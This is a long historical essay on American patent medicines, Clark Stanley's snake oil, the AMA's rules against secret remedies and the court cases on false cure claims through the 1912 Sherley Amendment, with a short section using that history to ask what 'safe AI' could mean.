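# Patent medicines, quackery and the problem of defining safe AI

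## Patent medicines and the question of what makes a product legitimate

Patent medicines were branded remedies, usually with a secret formula, that their makers sold directly to the public. The trade ran from the seventeenth century until well into the twentieth, and makers advertised their products for ailments from toothache to cancer. The name comes from the letters patent that English monarchs granted to favoured sellers, who could then advertise a royal endorsement. Very few makers held a patent in the modern sense, which would have forced them to publish their ingredients. They owned the brand instead. The journalist Samuel Hopkins Adams, in *The Great American Fraud* (1905), complained that the US Patent Office registered their trademarks without inquiring into what it was protecting.

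Historians usually class the patent medicine trade as quackery, which means selling treatments with claims the seller cannot support, whether or not the seller believes them. But for decades, neither doctors nor courts had an agreed test for telling these products from legitimate medicine. Governments, courts and companies now face a similar problem with artificial intelligence (AI), because they have to say which systems are safe without a settled test. The best documented attempts to define legitimate medicine in law are American.

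### How the trade worked

The economist Werner Troesken estimated in *The Elasticity of Demand With Respect to Product Failures* (2010) that Americans spent $0.39 a head on patent medicines in 1810 and $44.89 in 1939, both in 2009 dollars. Spending per head rose 114-fold over that period, while output per head rose about fivefold. In 1906 a witness told a congressional committee that American firms were making about 50,000 different remedies, according to Pilgrim Hall Museum's *Patent Medicine*.

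Makers sold mainly through newspaper advertisements, which relied mostly on testimonials. Adams describes how an agent for Paine's Celery Compound brought a Chicago newspaper a full-page advertisement with blank spaces, and offered to place it if the paper could fill them with praise from local politicians. Reporters collected the praise that day. Several of the politicians later admitted that they had never tasted the product. Warnings had little effect by comparison. A cut-rate Chicago drugstore put a sign in its window calling patent medicines worthless and had its salesmen repeat the message at the counter, yet the medicines made up a third of its sales.

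A buyer had little except her own experience to judge a remedy by, and that experience was misleading because most sick people recover regardless of what they take. Adams remarked that if even one illness in fifty were fatal, the earth would soon be depopulated. Customers who got better after taking a tonic credited the tonic and perhaps wrote to the maker. Since only survivors could write, a maker could fill a page with sincere letters praising a useless product.

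Many of the products also had effects that buyers could feel. Tonics contained up to 20 percent alcohol, and other popular remedies contained cocaine or opium, according to an article from NPR's health blog Shots carried by Arizona Public Radio (2013). Troesken adds laxatives, whose effects buyers could mistake for a sign that the medicine was driving the disease out. There was also the placebo effect, the comfort of being under treatment at all, which the medical historian Fred Gibbs told Shots people underestimate. Adams quotes the maker of Peruna, the most prominent tonic, acknowledging that customers read the advertising and had faith, and that the product "gives them a gentle stimulant and so they get well".

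Purchases for chronic disease are harder to explain, because the buyer saw one failure after another. Troesken explains them with a small model in which a buyer values a cure at *V* dollars and puts the chance that the next bottle will work at 1/(*k* + *f*), where *k* is her medical knowledge (1 means none) and *f* is the number of failures she has seen. The most she will pay is then *V*/(*k* + *f*). If *V* is 500 and *k* is 1, she will pay up to $250 after one failure, $167 after two and $125 after three. After 3,000 failures she will still pay about 17 cents. Her hope never reaches zero, so a maker whose bottle is cheap enough keeps her as a customer. He can also persuade her to disregard some of the failures by selling the same mixture under a new name. A doctor who honestly told her that the disease was incurable was at a disadvantage against such a seller.

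Troesken picked the formula partly because it has this property, and he concedes that it gives every failure the same weight, regardless of who took the medicine or which brand it was. So the model shows that a sensible person could go on buying, but it does not prove that buyers reasoned this way. This gives some support to those who doubt the older picture of hucksters preying on a gullible public, which the historian James Harvey Young drew in *The Toadstool Millionaires* (1961). A writer for the history blog Points has suggested that it may be time to understand the trade on its own terms.

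### Clark Stanley's snake oil

The best-known seller of the period is Clark Stanley, who called himself the "Rattle Snake King". Much of what survives about him comes from a pamphlet he published in 1897, which was half cowboy manual and half advertisement. The curator Emiko Hastings treats it with suspicion in *The Original Snake Oil Salesman*. Stanley said he was born in Abilene, Texas, in 1854, but the town dates from 1881. He also said that a Hopi medicine man had taught him the recipe for snake oil, and that he had killed hundreds of snakes before an audience at the 1893 World's Fair in Chicago and made his liniment (a rubbing oil) on the spot. No official list of exhibitors includes him, so if the show happened, it was unofficial.

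Stanley's liniment looked like a respectable product to shoppers. He opened a factory in Providence, Rhode Island, and sold the liniment for rheumatism, toothache, sore throat, partial paralysis and snake bites, among other things. The paper label on a bottle in the Shaker Museum's *Bottle, Apothecary* record has the words "Trade Mark Registered" and claims that the liniment is the best known "for the Cure of all Pain and Lameness". In a 1905 circular to druggists, Stanley warned against fraudulent imitations. He also assured customers that only druggists sold the real thing.

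Government chemists eventually tested Stanley's snake oil and found light mineral oil with about 1 percent fatty oil, probably beef fat, along with capsicum (red pepper) and possibly traces of camphor and turpentine. In 1916 the government charged Stanley under the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 with misbranding, which means selling a product with a label that is false, misleading or missing required information. He did not contest the charge, and the court fined him $20. Smithsonian magazine's *How Snake Oil Became a Symbol of Fraud and Deception* and Bottles and Extras' *The Rise and Fall of the Rattlesnake King* (2020) date the test to 1917, probably because the government printed its notice of the case that year. The size of the fine was not unusual. A New York company that pleaded guilty over a different remedy paid $40, according to the National Library of Medicine's record *Misbranding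 of "Mother Noble's Healing Syrup"* (1917).

The analysis showed what was in the bottle, but not whether the liniment eased a stiff joint. Capsicum and camphor are ingredients of ordinary muscle rubs today, so Stanley's mixture may well have given some relief under its false name. If he had sold pure rattlesnake oil, the name would have been accurate, but his customers would have known no more about whether it worked. Rattlesnake oil had long been a household remedy for rheumatism, a use Hastings traces to a French captain's account of Choctaw medicine in the 1750s. Nate Pedersen, who co-wrote a popular history of quackery, told Smithsonian magazine that oil from Chinese water snakes, which he regards as the original snake oil, was an effective anti-inflammatory. But Hastings finds little beyond circumstantial support for the story that American snake oil began as a copy of it.

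### Why doctors could not point to "real medicine"

For most of the nineteenth century, the medical profession could not supply the missing standard. Until about 1850 many doctors practised what historians call heroic medicine. According to the Connecticut Digital Newspaper Project's *Patent Medicines in Historical Newspapers*, they believed that illness came from an imbalance of the body's fluids and tried to restore the balance by bleeding, sweating and purging the patient. An 1867 medical editorial, *Caution and Simplicity, the True Test of Excellence*, recalled that thirty years earlier doctors had given at least sixty grains (about four grams) of calomel, a mercury compound, and drawn blood "by the quart", and some patients lost their teeth.

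These recollections come from doctors who had turned against the practice, so they deserve somewhat less weight. Another editorial, *One of the Lost Arts* (1875), objected that it was unfair to present the habits of "extreme men" as those of a whole generation. Opinion was also already shifting by 1846, when a medical journal reprinted Elisha Bartlett's *On the Recent Progress and Future Prospects of Practical Medicine*. The journal's editors welcomed a general return to milder treatment, though they had also heard of a professor who prescribed calomel by the tablespoonful.

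Doctors made much the same mistake as the tonic buyer. Large doses of mercury make a patient salivate heavily. In *The Remedial Value of Mercury*, a physician recalled that patients tended to start recovering at about the time the salivation appeared, so "the inference was natural" that the salivation had caused the recovery. His teachers were most pleased when a patient's gums became sore. They saw a strong bodily effect followed by a recovery, and nobody checked how many patients would have recovered without the mercury.

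Rival schools made matters worse because they disagreed with regular doctors about first principles. The followers of Samuel Thomson treated disease with steam baths and lobelia, a herb that causes vomiting. By the 1830s Thomson claimed three million adherents. American Heritage considers that an exaggeration, but regular physicians in Ohio reportedly conceded that a third of the state followed him. Homeopaths gave extremely diluted doses, and their patients recovered too. As a speaker admitted in *An Address Read before the Esculapian Society of the Wabash Valley* in 1857, regular doctors had to accept either that the tiny doses worked or that nature healed people unaided and much of the heroic dosing had been pointless. He said most chose the second explanation because it hurt their pride less.

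Regular doctors tried to say what set them apart. In *Hahnemann and Homœopathy*, an orthodox critic wrote that the regular system included every remedy that acts differently from the disease, in any dose "not absurdly small, or dangerously large". The dispute was about which doses were absurd and which were dangerous, so the definition is circular. Even secrecy did not clearly separate doctors from manufacturers. Adams quotes a speech in which W. A. Talbot, the president of the manufacturers' association, responded to doctors' calls for manufacturers to publish their formulas by saying that the same argument applied to doctors' own prescriptions.

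Controlled trials could have broken the deadlock, but they were not yet in use. In a controlled trial, researchers give a treatment to one group of patients, give a similar group a dummy or nothing, and compare the results. Natural recovery and the comfort of treatment occur in both groups, so any difference too large to be chance is due to the drug.

### What a rule can define

Without such a method, lawmakers and professional bodies needed another way to decide which products were legitimate. Broadly, they could write rules about the product, the claim, the seller or the evidence.

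Product rules are the easiest to enforce, because a chemist can test whether a medicine complies. From January 1906 North Dakota required a label on any non-prescription medicine that contained opium, cocaine or certain other drugs, or more than 5 percent alcohol. In response, the manufacturers' association resolved that its members would stop selling there. But such a rule does not cover a remedy that is harmless and useless. A rule about claims can cover that remedy, as the misbranding charge against Stanley did, but enforcing it requires knowing which claims are false. That was difficult when experts disagreed, and in 1911 the Supreme Court held that the federal law did not cover mistaken praise of a drug's curative powers.

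Regular physicians preferred to regulate the seller. According to American Heritage, in the early 1800s they persuaded state after state to license doctors and penalise anyone who practised without a licence. Licensing can keep out the untrained, but the doctor who gave sixty grains of calomel could have held a licence. Only a rule about evidence directly addresses whether a remedy works. It is also the most demanding kind of rule, because it requires an agreed method of testing and somebody with authority to judge the results. American law did not require proof that drugs work until 1962.

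Lawmakers also had to decide what the evidence should show. A product is effective if it does what its seller claims, in the people and conditions for which he sells it. Safety concerns the harm it may do. A product can have one without the other. Opium does stop pain, but Adams objected to the soothing syrups because they could kill the infants who took them. Stanley's liniment was probably harmless on a sore shoulder, but it could harm a patient with partial paralysis by keeping her from a doctor. A medicine's safety depends partly on what people use it for, which is why intended use, the purpose for which the seller offers a product, is so important in medical law.

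### What "a safe AI system" might mean

People already use the language of quackery to describe AI. Smithsonian magazine notes that two computer scientists have used "snake oil" for misleading claims about what AI can do. Their complaint is about effectiveness. Safety is a separate matter, and "a safe AI system" could mean at least four things.

The word "safe" may describe the model alone, meaning the trained program without anything around it. A tester would then examine what the model can do and how it tends to behave. But much dangerous knowledge is also useful. A model that can explain how poisons act can help a toxicologist or a murderer. So one might instead judge the model together with its safeguards, the measures meant to stop it from giving harmful help. Some safeguards are filters outside the model, and others are refusals that the developer has trained into it, so the boundary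 between model and safeguard is not sharp. The verdict may also change once a user finds a way around the safeguards.

Or "safe" may describe a particular use, since the same model might be safe for drafting letters and unsafe for setting insulin doses. This is the closest to intended use in medicine, but the developer of a general-purpose model offers it for almost anything, and customers find further uses that nobody declared. Finally, people sometimes use "safe" to describe the company, meaning that it tests carefully, reports accidents, and gives someone inside it the power to stop a release. That judges the seller, and it has the same weakness as a doctor's licence, because a careful company can still release a dangerous model.

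A regulator who asks for "safe AI" without choosing one of these meanings may get an accurate answer about the wrong one. Each meaning also requires different evidence. Testing a model without its filters reveals little about the filters, and inspecting a company's procedures reveals little about the model or its filters.

Medicine's difficulty may or may not carry over to AI. Unlike Stanley's customers, AI users can often check whether the product works, for example by running a program it wrote. But harm from an AI system may be rare, or fall on somebody other than the user. In that case, even a million satisfied customers are weak evidence of safety, just as testimonials were weak evidence of cures. If the difficulty does carry over, the practical question is which of medicine's solutions also apply to AI.

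## The American Medical Association's rules against secret remedies

Around 1900 American doctors had no reliable way to find out which remedies worked, so they judged remedies by how their makers behaved. They called a remedy "ethical" if its maker disclosed the contents and did not advertise to the public. In June 1904 representatives of the state medical journals tried to make this custom a written rule, according to *Proprietaries* (1904). To advertise in the journals, a maker would have to publish every ingredient and its amount, so that a doctor could work out the dose, and would have to stop advertising in the ordinary press. The representatives put off a final decision for a year.

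Both requirements served a purpose. A doctor who does not know what is in a mixture cannot judge the dose, and a maker who sells only through doctors has to persuade people with some training. But a maker could meet both and still sell a useless drug, and some makers found ways to evade them. Adams noticed that the maker of Syrup of Figs advertised it in newspapers as an extract of figs but admitted in medical journal advertisements that it was a preparation of senna, a common laxative. He also described a physician's article announcing a new drug. A leading medical journal rejected the article after learning that the drug was a proprietary, a branded product controlled by one firm. The journal then refused an offer to pay advertising rates for printing it as editorial matter. More than twenty other medical publications later printed the article at the same time.

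### What the Council asked of a maker

In early 1905 the American Medical Association (AMA), the national body of regular physicians, created a Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry to apply a common standard. Simmons (1905), the editor of the Association's journal, announced it in *Letter from Chicago*. Formally, the council's fifteen members advised the journal on which advertisements to accept. In practice they would examine any preparation, advertised or not, and list those they approved in a book called *New and Nonofficial Remedies*. One member was Harvey Wiley, the government's chief chemist.

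The Council's secretary, Puckner (1919), in *The Council on Pharmacy and Chemistry, Present and Future*, explained the ten rules then in force.

| Rule | What the Council required |
|---|---|
| 1 | The maker gives the composition, with amounts, for publication |
| 2 | The maker supplies methods by which a chemist can check the composition |
| 3 and 4 | No advertising to the public, direct or indirect, unless the Council thinks it safe for that product |
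| 5 | Truthful statements about the product's origin and source |
| 6 | No unwarranted, exaggerated or misleading claims about what the product treats |
| 7 | Amounts of poisonous ingredients on the label |
| 8 | No misleading name, no name that suggests a treatment, and no fanciful name for an established drug |
| 9 | The maker tells the Council of any patent claims |
| 10 | The product is not useless, irrational or a needless variation on an established drug |

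Rule 2 mattered because a maker could disclose some facts about a drug without telling doctors what it was. The firm that sold Venarsen described it as a "comparatively nontoxic, organic, arsenic compound" and gave the exact weight of arsenic. Some doctors injected it into patients' veins, thinking it resembled salvarsan, the arsenic drug for syphilis. It actually contained sodium cacodylate, a form in which arsenic is well known to have little effect.

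Before rejecting a product, the Council told the maker its objections and gave him a chance to address them. He could change a label or withdraw a claim, but he could not fix a worthless drug. Acceptance usually lasted three years, after which the Council examined the product again.

Rules 6 and 10 went beyond conduct and required that the claims be true and the product useful. The Council had little evidence for judging this. Puckner complained that the profession commonly accepted individual impressions as dependable evidence, and that it was often "almost embarrassing" to dismiss the word of a well-meaning doctor. A drug could enter the book if it gave "promise" of therapeutic value. Makers of mixtures had to show that the combination made sense, but many offered only testimonials.

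The Council also could not force anyone to take part. *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines, Vol. 2 of 2*, which the AMA published in 1922, reports that companies developing new medicinal chemicals supported the Council almost without exception. They could protect their products with a seventeen-year patent. Firms that sold ordinary mixtures under trade names did not support it. They had nothing to patent, but a trade name gave them a monopoly that never expired, and the Council's rules on names and claims threatened that monopoly.

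### Peruna and the newspapers

The Council wrote for doctors, but the series that Adams began in Collier's magazine in October 1905 reached the people who bought remedies for themselves. His second article was about Peruna, which Samuel Hartman owned and sold as a cure for catarrh. The word ordinarily meant a stuffy or inflamed nose and throat, but Hartman's book also applied it to pneumonia ("catarrh of the lungs") and appendicitis.

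Adams found that Peruna was about one part commercial alcohol to three parts water. Its seven drugs together made up less than half of 1 percent, too little to have any effect. A former agent said it cost 15 to 18 cents a bottle, including the bottle and wrapper, and it sold for a dollar. Hartman repeatedly told Adams that no drug cures disease, except possibly quinine for malaria.

The harm came mostly from the alcohol. In August 1905 the federal Office of Indian Affairs banned its licensed traders from selling Peruna, which it had found "too tempting and effective" as an intoxicant. Other customers did not know they were drinking alcohol. Adams retells a case from the AMA's journal in which a doctor diagnosed chronic alcoholism in a clergyman who, according to his son, had never touched liquor. The clergyman had been taking Peruna for tiredness. Disclosure would have helped him, because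 he needed no medical training to understand the word "alcohol" on a label.

Newspapers had a financial reason to oppose laws against secret remedies. F. J. Cheney, the maker of Hall's Catarrh Cure, told his fellow manufacturers that he printed a clause in red on every advertising contract, ending the contract if the state passed a hostile law, such as one that forced makers to publish their formulas. When an Illinois legislator tried, as Cheney put it, to extract $300 from him with a threatened bill, Cheney wrote to about forty papers and asked them to look at their contracts. The next week, he said, "every one of them had an article".

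Cheney was boasting to colleagues, so he may have exaggerated his success, but the clause was real. Adams printed a facsimile of Cheney's contract with a Kansas newspaper, and he reports that many large firms copied the idea. A *President's Inaugural Address* to a medical society, citing Collier's, added that the contracts also ended if the paper printed anything against the makers' interests. It put the makers' spending on newspaper advertising at more than forty million dollars a year. Readers were not pressing for change either. When the Pittsburgh Gazette tried refusing all patent medicine advertisements, the public did not support it, and it went back to accepting them.

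Medical journals depended on the same kind of money. In *Proprietary Pharmacists and State Medical Association Journals* (1905), a hostile editor listed the products that a disclosure rule would shut out, including Listerine and Antikamnia, and lamented that they came from "the most liberal and prompt-paying firms". *Inconsistency, Thou Art—A State Medical Journal* (1907) accused the Michigan state society's journal of taking advertisements that its own rules excluded.

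### What the chemists could expose

When makers would not disclose their ingredients, chemists could identify them. Arthur Cramp, a doctor who began writing about quackery for the AMA in 1906, made this an ongoing operation. According to Skeptic magazine, he joined the AMA's new Propaganda for Reform Department in 1914. He worked with the AMA's chemists and published what they found in the remedies. He also kept files on hundreds of sellers, largely from material that AMA members sent him, and shared information with state medical boards, government agencies and the police. His exposures were collected in *Nostrums and Quackery*, which grew to three volumes. The department, later renamed the Bureau of Investigation, closed in 1975.

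The British Medical Association published similar analyses in *Secret Remedies: What They Cost and What They Contain* (1909). The book included costs because sellers justified high prices with stories of herbs from remote prairies and elaborate chemical processes. The Association was judging its own work when it suggested, in the preface to the sequel, that the book had perhaps done more than anything else to open the eyes of the public and the legislature.

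Chemical analysis was decisive when a remedy contained no active ingredient, or one that everyone understood, but much less so when the drug was potent and doctors disagreed about it.

### Antikamnia

Antikamnia was a painkiller that a St. Louis company sold from 1890. The company marketed it mainly to physicians, through medical journals and free samples, so it largely passed the advertising half of the test. But the company kept the formula secret, although some doctors may not have noticed. An admiring notice in *Medical News and Miscellany* described it as a new combination of coal tar derivatives "of the series CnH2n-6". No reader could have made the powder or identified its ingredients from this description, although it sounded like disclosure.

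Doctors endorsed Antikamnia. *A Remedy in Nervous Disorders When Characterized by Melancholia*, an item from 1897, quotes a medical reference book by Frank P. Foster, the editor of the New York Medical Journal. Foster wrote that Antikamnia lowered fever more slowly than acetanilid, a cheap coal tar drug, but had the advantage of little or no depressing effect on the heart.

In June 1905 the Council published an analysis of several such products. Its chemists had bought sealed packages in different cities, and at least two chemists examined each product. Antikamnia was 68 percent acetanilid, with baking soda, caffeine and citric acid. Foster had found Antikamnia safer than acetanilid, which was already its main ingredient unless the formula had changed since 1897.

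Acetanilid relieved pain and fever, but it could also weaken the heart, sometimes fatally. *The Abolition of Secret Remedies* (1905) observed that very few medical journals had mentioned the Council's report. Some doctors rejected the warning. *As to Proprietary Medicines* insisted that no other potent drug was as safe as the coal tar remedies, and argued that if they were poisons then so were quinine and baking soda.

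Nobody had good figures to settle the matter. In December 1905 Collier's listed 22 deaths from headache remedies containing acetanilid, gathered from newspapers. A trade paper, the Western Druggist, checked the list, and *An Ugly Fight* (1906), an editorial in an Atlanta medical journal, reprinted the results. One man had shot himself and another had taken morphine. The Western Druggist could find no record of four of the deaths. But in one case the coroner had named acetanilid as a contributing cause, and in another a doctor blamed an overdose of headache tablets that a druggist had made up himself. Government chemists later reported that deaths had risen since 1904. *The Coal Tar Products Again* replied that the AMA and the magazines had been searching the country for cases during those years. This is a reasonable objection to the count, but it does not show that the drug was safe.

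The Bureau of Chemistry instead questioned 925 physicians. *The Harmful Effects of Acetanilide, Antipyrin, and Phenacetin* (1909) reports that the profession had come to consider these drugs much more dangerous than it once had. Of the doctors who used acetanilid, 87 percent gave no more than five grains (about a third of a gram) at a time. Foster's book had allowed up to ten grains of Antikamnia, which would contain nearly seven grains of acetanilid if the drug made up 68 percent of the product.

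Antikamnia's danger came from its drug, acetanilid, though secrecy made it worse. If the company had published the formula and advertised only to doctors, the same powder would have met the profession's definition of an ethical product. After the 1906 Food and Drugs Act required labels to name acetanilid, the company switched its American products to a related drug, phenacetin, and advertised them as free of acetanilid. The conduct test could also exclude useful medicines. Puckner conceded that some proprietaries might have "distinct therapeutic value" and still break the Council's rules.

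The best defence of disclosure is that it let other people test the products. When a patient collapsed after taking a remedy, a doctor who knew it contained acetanilid could draw on what the profession had learned about that drug, including the dose. If the formula was secret, he learned only about that brand. Disclosure also made it possible to test products that supposedly contained secretin, a digestive hormone. *The Propaganda for Reform in Proprietary Medicines* recounts that the Council asked the Chicago physiologist A. J. Carlson to test them. He and his colleagues found no secretin in the commercial products, and they found that even enormous doses of secretin had no effect when placed directly in the intestine. Carlson would not have known what to look for if he had been given only a trade name. According to the preface, false statements of composition had become less conspicuous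 since the first volume, and many of the newer reports dealt with unwarranted claims of benefit.

### Was the profession protecting its trade?

Manufacturers and druggists said the campaign was really about fees. *An Ugly Fight* reprints an article from the National Druggist that calls the AMA a "gigantic medical trust" and quotes doctors to support the charge. Horatio C. Wood Jr., one of the campaign's leaders, had written that the money spent on advertising proprietaries was "coming out of the pockets of the doctors". A California medical journal warned doctors that a patient who learned the name of a proprietary would buy it again without a prescription, and that they would then have "lost a patient".

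These quotations show that doctors were thinking about money, but not that the analyses were wrong, since a manufacturer could have hired his own chemist to repeat them. The AMA also gave up income. The National Druggist itself gloated that makers had withdrawn their advertisements from the Association's journal until hardly any remained. The sacrifice may have been modest, though. *Proprietary Medicines* (1905) points out that the journal had carried such advertisements until a year or so earlier, and that subscriptions alone could now support it.

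The charge is stronger against the ban on advertising to the public. The Council discouraged makers from naming diseases on their labels, so patients depended more on doctors to learn what a medicine was for. Puckner defended the ban by arguing that people would overuse even a simple laxative if newspapers promoted it, and the Peruna drinkers are some evidence for this. But the Western Druggist replied that nearly every case of drug habit its contributors had seen began with a physician's prescription.

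Doctors also made exceptions for sellers they admired. *The Relation of the Advertiser to the Reader* reports that leading physicians, all strict followers of the profession's code, paid enormous prices for Koch's lymph, a tuberculosis remedy from the celebrated bacteriologist Robert Koch. They injected it into patients without knowing what it contained, and it proved dangerous and sometimes deadly.

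## The 1911 cancer-cure case and the law on false claims

The American Medical Association could embarrass a seller, but only the government could fine him or seize his goods. If the complaint was that a remedy did not work, government lawyers had to persuade a court that the seller's claim was false. In three Supreme Court cases between 1902 and 1916, and a fourth in 1949, sellers made much the same argument, that a healing claim is an opinion nobody can prove false because doctors disagree about what cures disease.

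### The magnetic healers' mail

The American School of Magnetic Healing, in Nevada, Missouri, taught that the mind causes much illness and can cure it. It treated patients across the country by letter. According to the school's account in the US Supreme Court case *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty* (1902), it received about 3,000 letters and $1,000 to $1,600 a day.

Federal law let the Postmaster General stop the mail of anyone who used it to obtain money by false or fraudulent promises. In May 1900, after a hearing, he issued a "fraud order" against the school. He told the local postmaster, J. M. McAnnulty, to mark its incoming letters "fraudulent" and send them back. By the time the school sued, about 25,000 letters had piled up at the post office.

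The government argued that the suit should fail even if everything the school said about its business was true. That was risky, because the Court then had to accept that the school offered "practical scientific treatment" to satisfied customers. The school won on those facts. Justice Rufus Peckham wrote for the Supreme Court that there was "no exact standard of absolute truth" by which to prove the school's claims false. He reasoned that a hopeful state of mind does help some patients, but nobody can say exactly how much, so a healer who rated the effect far higher than most intelligent people would was still only giving an opinion.

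Peckham then argued that if the Postmaster General could return the magnetic healers' mail as fraudulent, he could do the same to practitioners of other disputed treatments. Some people had great faith in electricity as a remedy while others thought it worthless, and many believed that vaccination prevented smallpox while others denied it. Homeopaths and regular doctors dismissed each other's methods, yet patients recovered under both. Peckham admitted that some of these opinions might be better supported than others, but he called this a difference "of degree only".

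This is the weak point in his reasoning, because any test of a medical claim has to measure how well the claim is supported. The ruling is easier to defend as a limit on one official, who could cut off a business's income on "evidence satisfactory to him". The Court also left McAnnulty free to show at a trial that the school was dishonest in practice. Two justices dissented without writing an opinion, according to Vile (2009), *American School of Magnetic Healing v. McAnnulty (1902)*.

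A trial might have gone badly for the government. In a Missouri libel suit, *Weltmer v. Bishop*, magnetic healers won a $750 judgment, which the defendant appealed. Patients testified for the healers, and most said regular physicians had already treated them without success. The report of the case describes these witnesses as unbiased and honest, and adds that if the jury believed them, the healers had cured people much as they advertised. Patent medicine advertisements gave readers the same kind of evidence, testimonials from patients.

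### What sellers had to put on the label

In 1906 Congress passed the Food and Drugs Act, which made it a crime to ship a misbranded drug from one state to another. The Act's definition of a drug included any substance or mixture that the seller intended for the "cure, mitigation, or prevention of disease", so a secret remedy counted as a drug whatever was in it.

Sellers now had to state on the label how much alcohol, morphine, opium, cocaine, heroin, chloroform, cannabis, acetanilid or any of a few other drugs a medicine contained. They could not pass it off as another product or misstate where they had made it. The law also banned any label statement "regarding such article, or the ingredients or substances contained therein" that was "false or misleading in any particular". A seller could break these rules without knowing that his label was wrong.

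The Act did not require anyone to publish a full formula or test whether a medicine worked. If it covered worthless cures at all, it did so only through its general ban on false statements.

### Dr. Johnson's cancer treatment

The defendant in the US Supreme Court case *United States v. Johnson* (1911) had shipped "Dr. Johnson's Mild Combination Treatment for Cancer" from Missouri to Washington, D.C. The treatment consisted of six preparations, with names such as "Cancerine tablets", "Blood purifier" and "Special No. 4". On the blood purifier's label, Johnson promised "splendid results in the treatment of cancer" and advised customers to keep taking it for a while after the cancer "has been killed and removed". He recommended Special No. 4 for softening and shrinking lumps. The labels also carried the words "Guaranteed under the Pure Food and Drugs Act", which a buyer might easily have mistaken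 for government approval.

Prosecutors alleged that each product was "wholly worthless" and that Johnson knew it. No jury considered the evidence, because the district judge threw out the indictment, ruling that the Act did not cover claims of a cure. The Supreme Court therefore assumed that the labels were false, or at least misleading, and decided only whether the Act prohibited them.

Johnson's lawyer, James Harkless, had also represented the magnetic healers. He argued that a promise of benefit is a forecast, and so can only be an opinion. He said that schools of medicine differed radically, that some denied any drug had any value, and that nobody had found a way "to harmonize these warring factions". He added that judges should resolve doubts about a criminal statute in the defendant's favour.

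Government lawyers replied that extravagant cure-all claims were one of the main evils behind the public campaign for the Act. Opponents of the bill had objected in Congress that it would cover false claims of a cure, and they had lost. Congress had also rejected a substitute bill that left such claims out. The lawyers added that the law already dealt with differences of opinion in many fields. Courts decided whether a doctor had shown the skill of an average member of his profession, they relied on medical opinion to decide who was insane, and quarantine laws depended on scientific opinion. The lawyers also denied that cure-all claims were opinions in any scientific sense. They said the claims were the work of charlatans and could usually be proved false "without real dispute".

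#### Holmes's reading

Justice Oliver Wendell Holmes, writing for the majority, sided with Johnson. He held that the general ban covered only false statements about a product's identity, possibly including its strength, quality and purity. On this reading, the ban stopped a seller from labeling mineral oil as snake oil but not from claiming that a worthless mixture cured cancer.

Holmes began by arguing that, in ordinary usage, a false statement regarding the ingredients naturally meant a false statement of what the ingredients were, and a false statement regarding the article likewise meant a false statement of what the article was. The Act's specific examples of misbranding, such as imitation and undisclosed alcohol, also concerned identity. Congress had asked the government's Bureau of Chemistry to determine whether a product was misbranded. Holmes thought this natural if the question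 was what a bottle contained, but hardly so if the question was what medical effects it had.

Holmes was more persuasive on honest mistakes. The Act punished sellers even when they did not know that their labels were false, so a ban on false cure claims would also have covered sellers who sincerely believed in their products. Holmes thought it reasonable to hold a seller responsible for unknowing errors about the contents of his bottle, but "a very different and unlikely step" to punish him for "mistaken praise". Citing the magnetic healers' case, he doubted that Congress had meant to set criteria "in regions where opinions are far apart".

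Holmes left prosecutors a possible way around the ruling. If they had alleged that Johnson's bottles contained only water, a court might have found that the labels implied something else was in them, which would have been a false statement of identity. Holmes did not say whether this argument would succeed.

#### Hughes's dissent

Justice Charles Evans Hughes dissented, joined by Justices John Marshall Harlan and William Day. He thought Holmes had given one phrase far too much weight. Congress had banned false statements about the article *or* its ingredients, and if it had wanted to cover only identity, it could easily have said so. The specific examples came after the word "also", so Hughes read them as adding to the general ban rather than limiting it.

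Hughes then noted that sellers of secret remedies used trade names and disclosed only the ingredients that the Act required. Their labels contained few statements about what the product was that could be false, but many promises. If the ban did not cover those promises, it would hardly apply to these products.

The drafting history also supported Hughes. The Senate bill originally covered false statements "regarding the ingredients". Some people feared that this might cover more than a medicine's identity, and the Senate narrowed the phrase to statements "as to the constituent ingredients". The House removed "constituent" and put "regarding" back. Negotiators from the two chambers then added the words "such article, or", so that the ban covered statements about the medicine as a whole. Hughes found it hard to believe that Congress would have widened the wording if it had wanted the narrow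 meaning. Holmes did not discuss this history.

Hughes agreed that the Act did not cover opinions, but he wrote that some claims were "downright falsehoods" even with the broadest allowance for medical disagreement. His test was whether everyone who knew the facts would agree that the product was worthless. If the claim turned out to be a matter of opinion, the judge should order an acquittal. This answers part of Holmes's worry about mistaken praise, because it would have protected a seller whose remedy had some serious medical support, though not one who sincerely believed in something everybody else knew to be useless.

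Finally, Hughes pointed to nearly thirty cases in which sellers had pleaded guilty or not defended their seized goods. They included Gowan's Pneumonia Cure, which its seller had described as a food for the lungs, and Eyelin, which supposedly rejuvenated the eye. Another seller had pleaded guilty to claiming that a product called Cancerine cured cancer "in all its forms". These cases show that officials had applied the Act to cure claims from the start. They are weaker evidence that the officials were right, because a seller who expected a fine as small as Clark Stanley's $20 had little reason to fight the charge.

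### How far the wording was to blame

Johnson escaped trial because of how the Court interpreted "misbranded". This was a problem with the statute's wording, and Congress amended the Act fifteen months later. Hughes's interpretation also fits the drafting history better, so the original wording might have been enough if two more justices had agreed with him.

Better wording could not solve the harder problem of deciding when a claim about a cure is factually false. If the Act had expressly banned false claims of a cure, a prosecutor could have won against somebody selling coloured water for cancer. But many remedies had the support of a few honest doctors. In those cases the jury would have heard physicians on both sides describe their own experience. There was no accepted method for deciding which of them was right until controlled studies provided one.

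Johnson was charged with selling products he knew were worthless, so on the assumed facts his case did not raise the harder problem of sellers who honestly believe their claims. The majority ruled for him largely because the same words in the Act, if they covered him, would also have covered sellers who were merely mistaken.

### The 1912 amendment and the seller's state of mind

Under the Sherley Amendment of August 1912, a drug was also misbranded if its package or label carried a statement about its "curative or therapeutic effect" that was "false and fraudulent". Congress chose to focus on the seller's honesty, though it could have accepted Hughes's test and banned claims that every informed person knew to be false.

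Because of the word "and," prosecutors now had to prove both that a claim about a cure was false and that the seller meant to deceive. A statement about identity still broke the law if it was false or misleading, even if the seller had made an honest mistake.

The amendment reached the Supreme Court in a case about Eckman's Alterative, a two-dollar tonic containing 14 percent alcohol by volume. An "alterative" was a medicine that supposedly restored the body's normal functions. In December 1912 the government moved to condemn a shipment of the tonic that the manufacturer had sent from Chicago to Omaha. A circular in each package described the tonic as effective in preventing pneumonia and added, "We know it has cured and that it has and will cure Tuberculosis." The government alleged that no known medicine could be relied on to cure tuberculosis.

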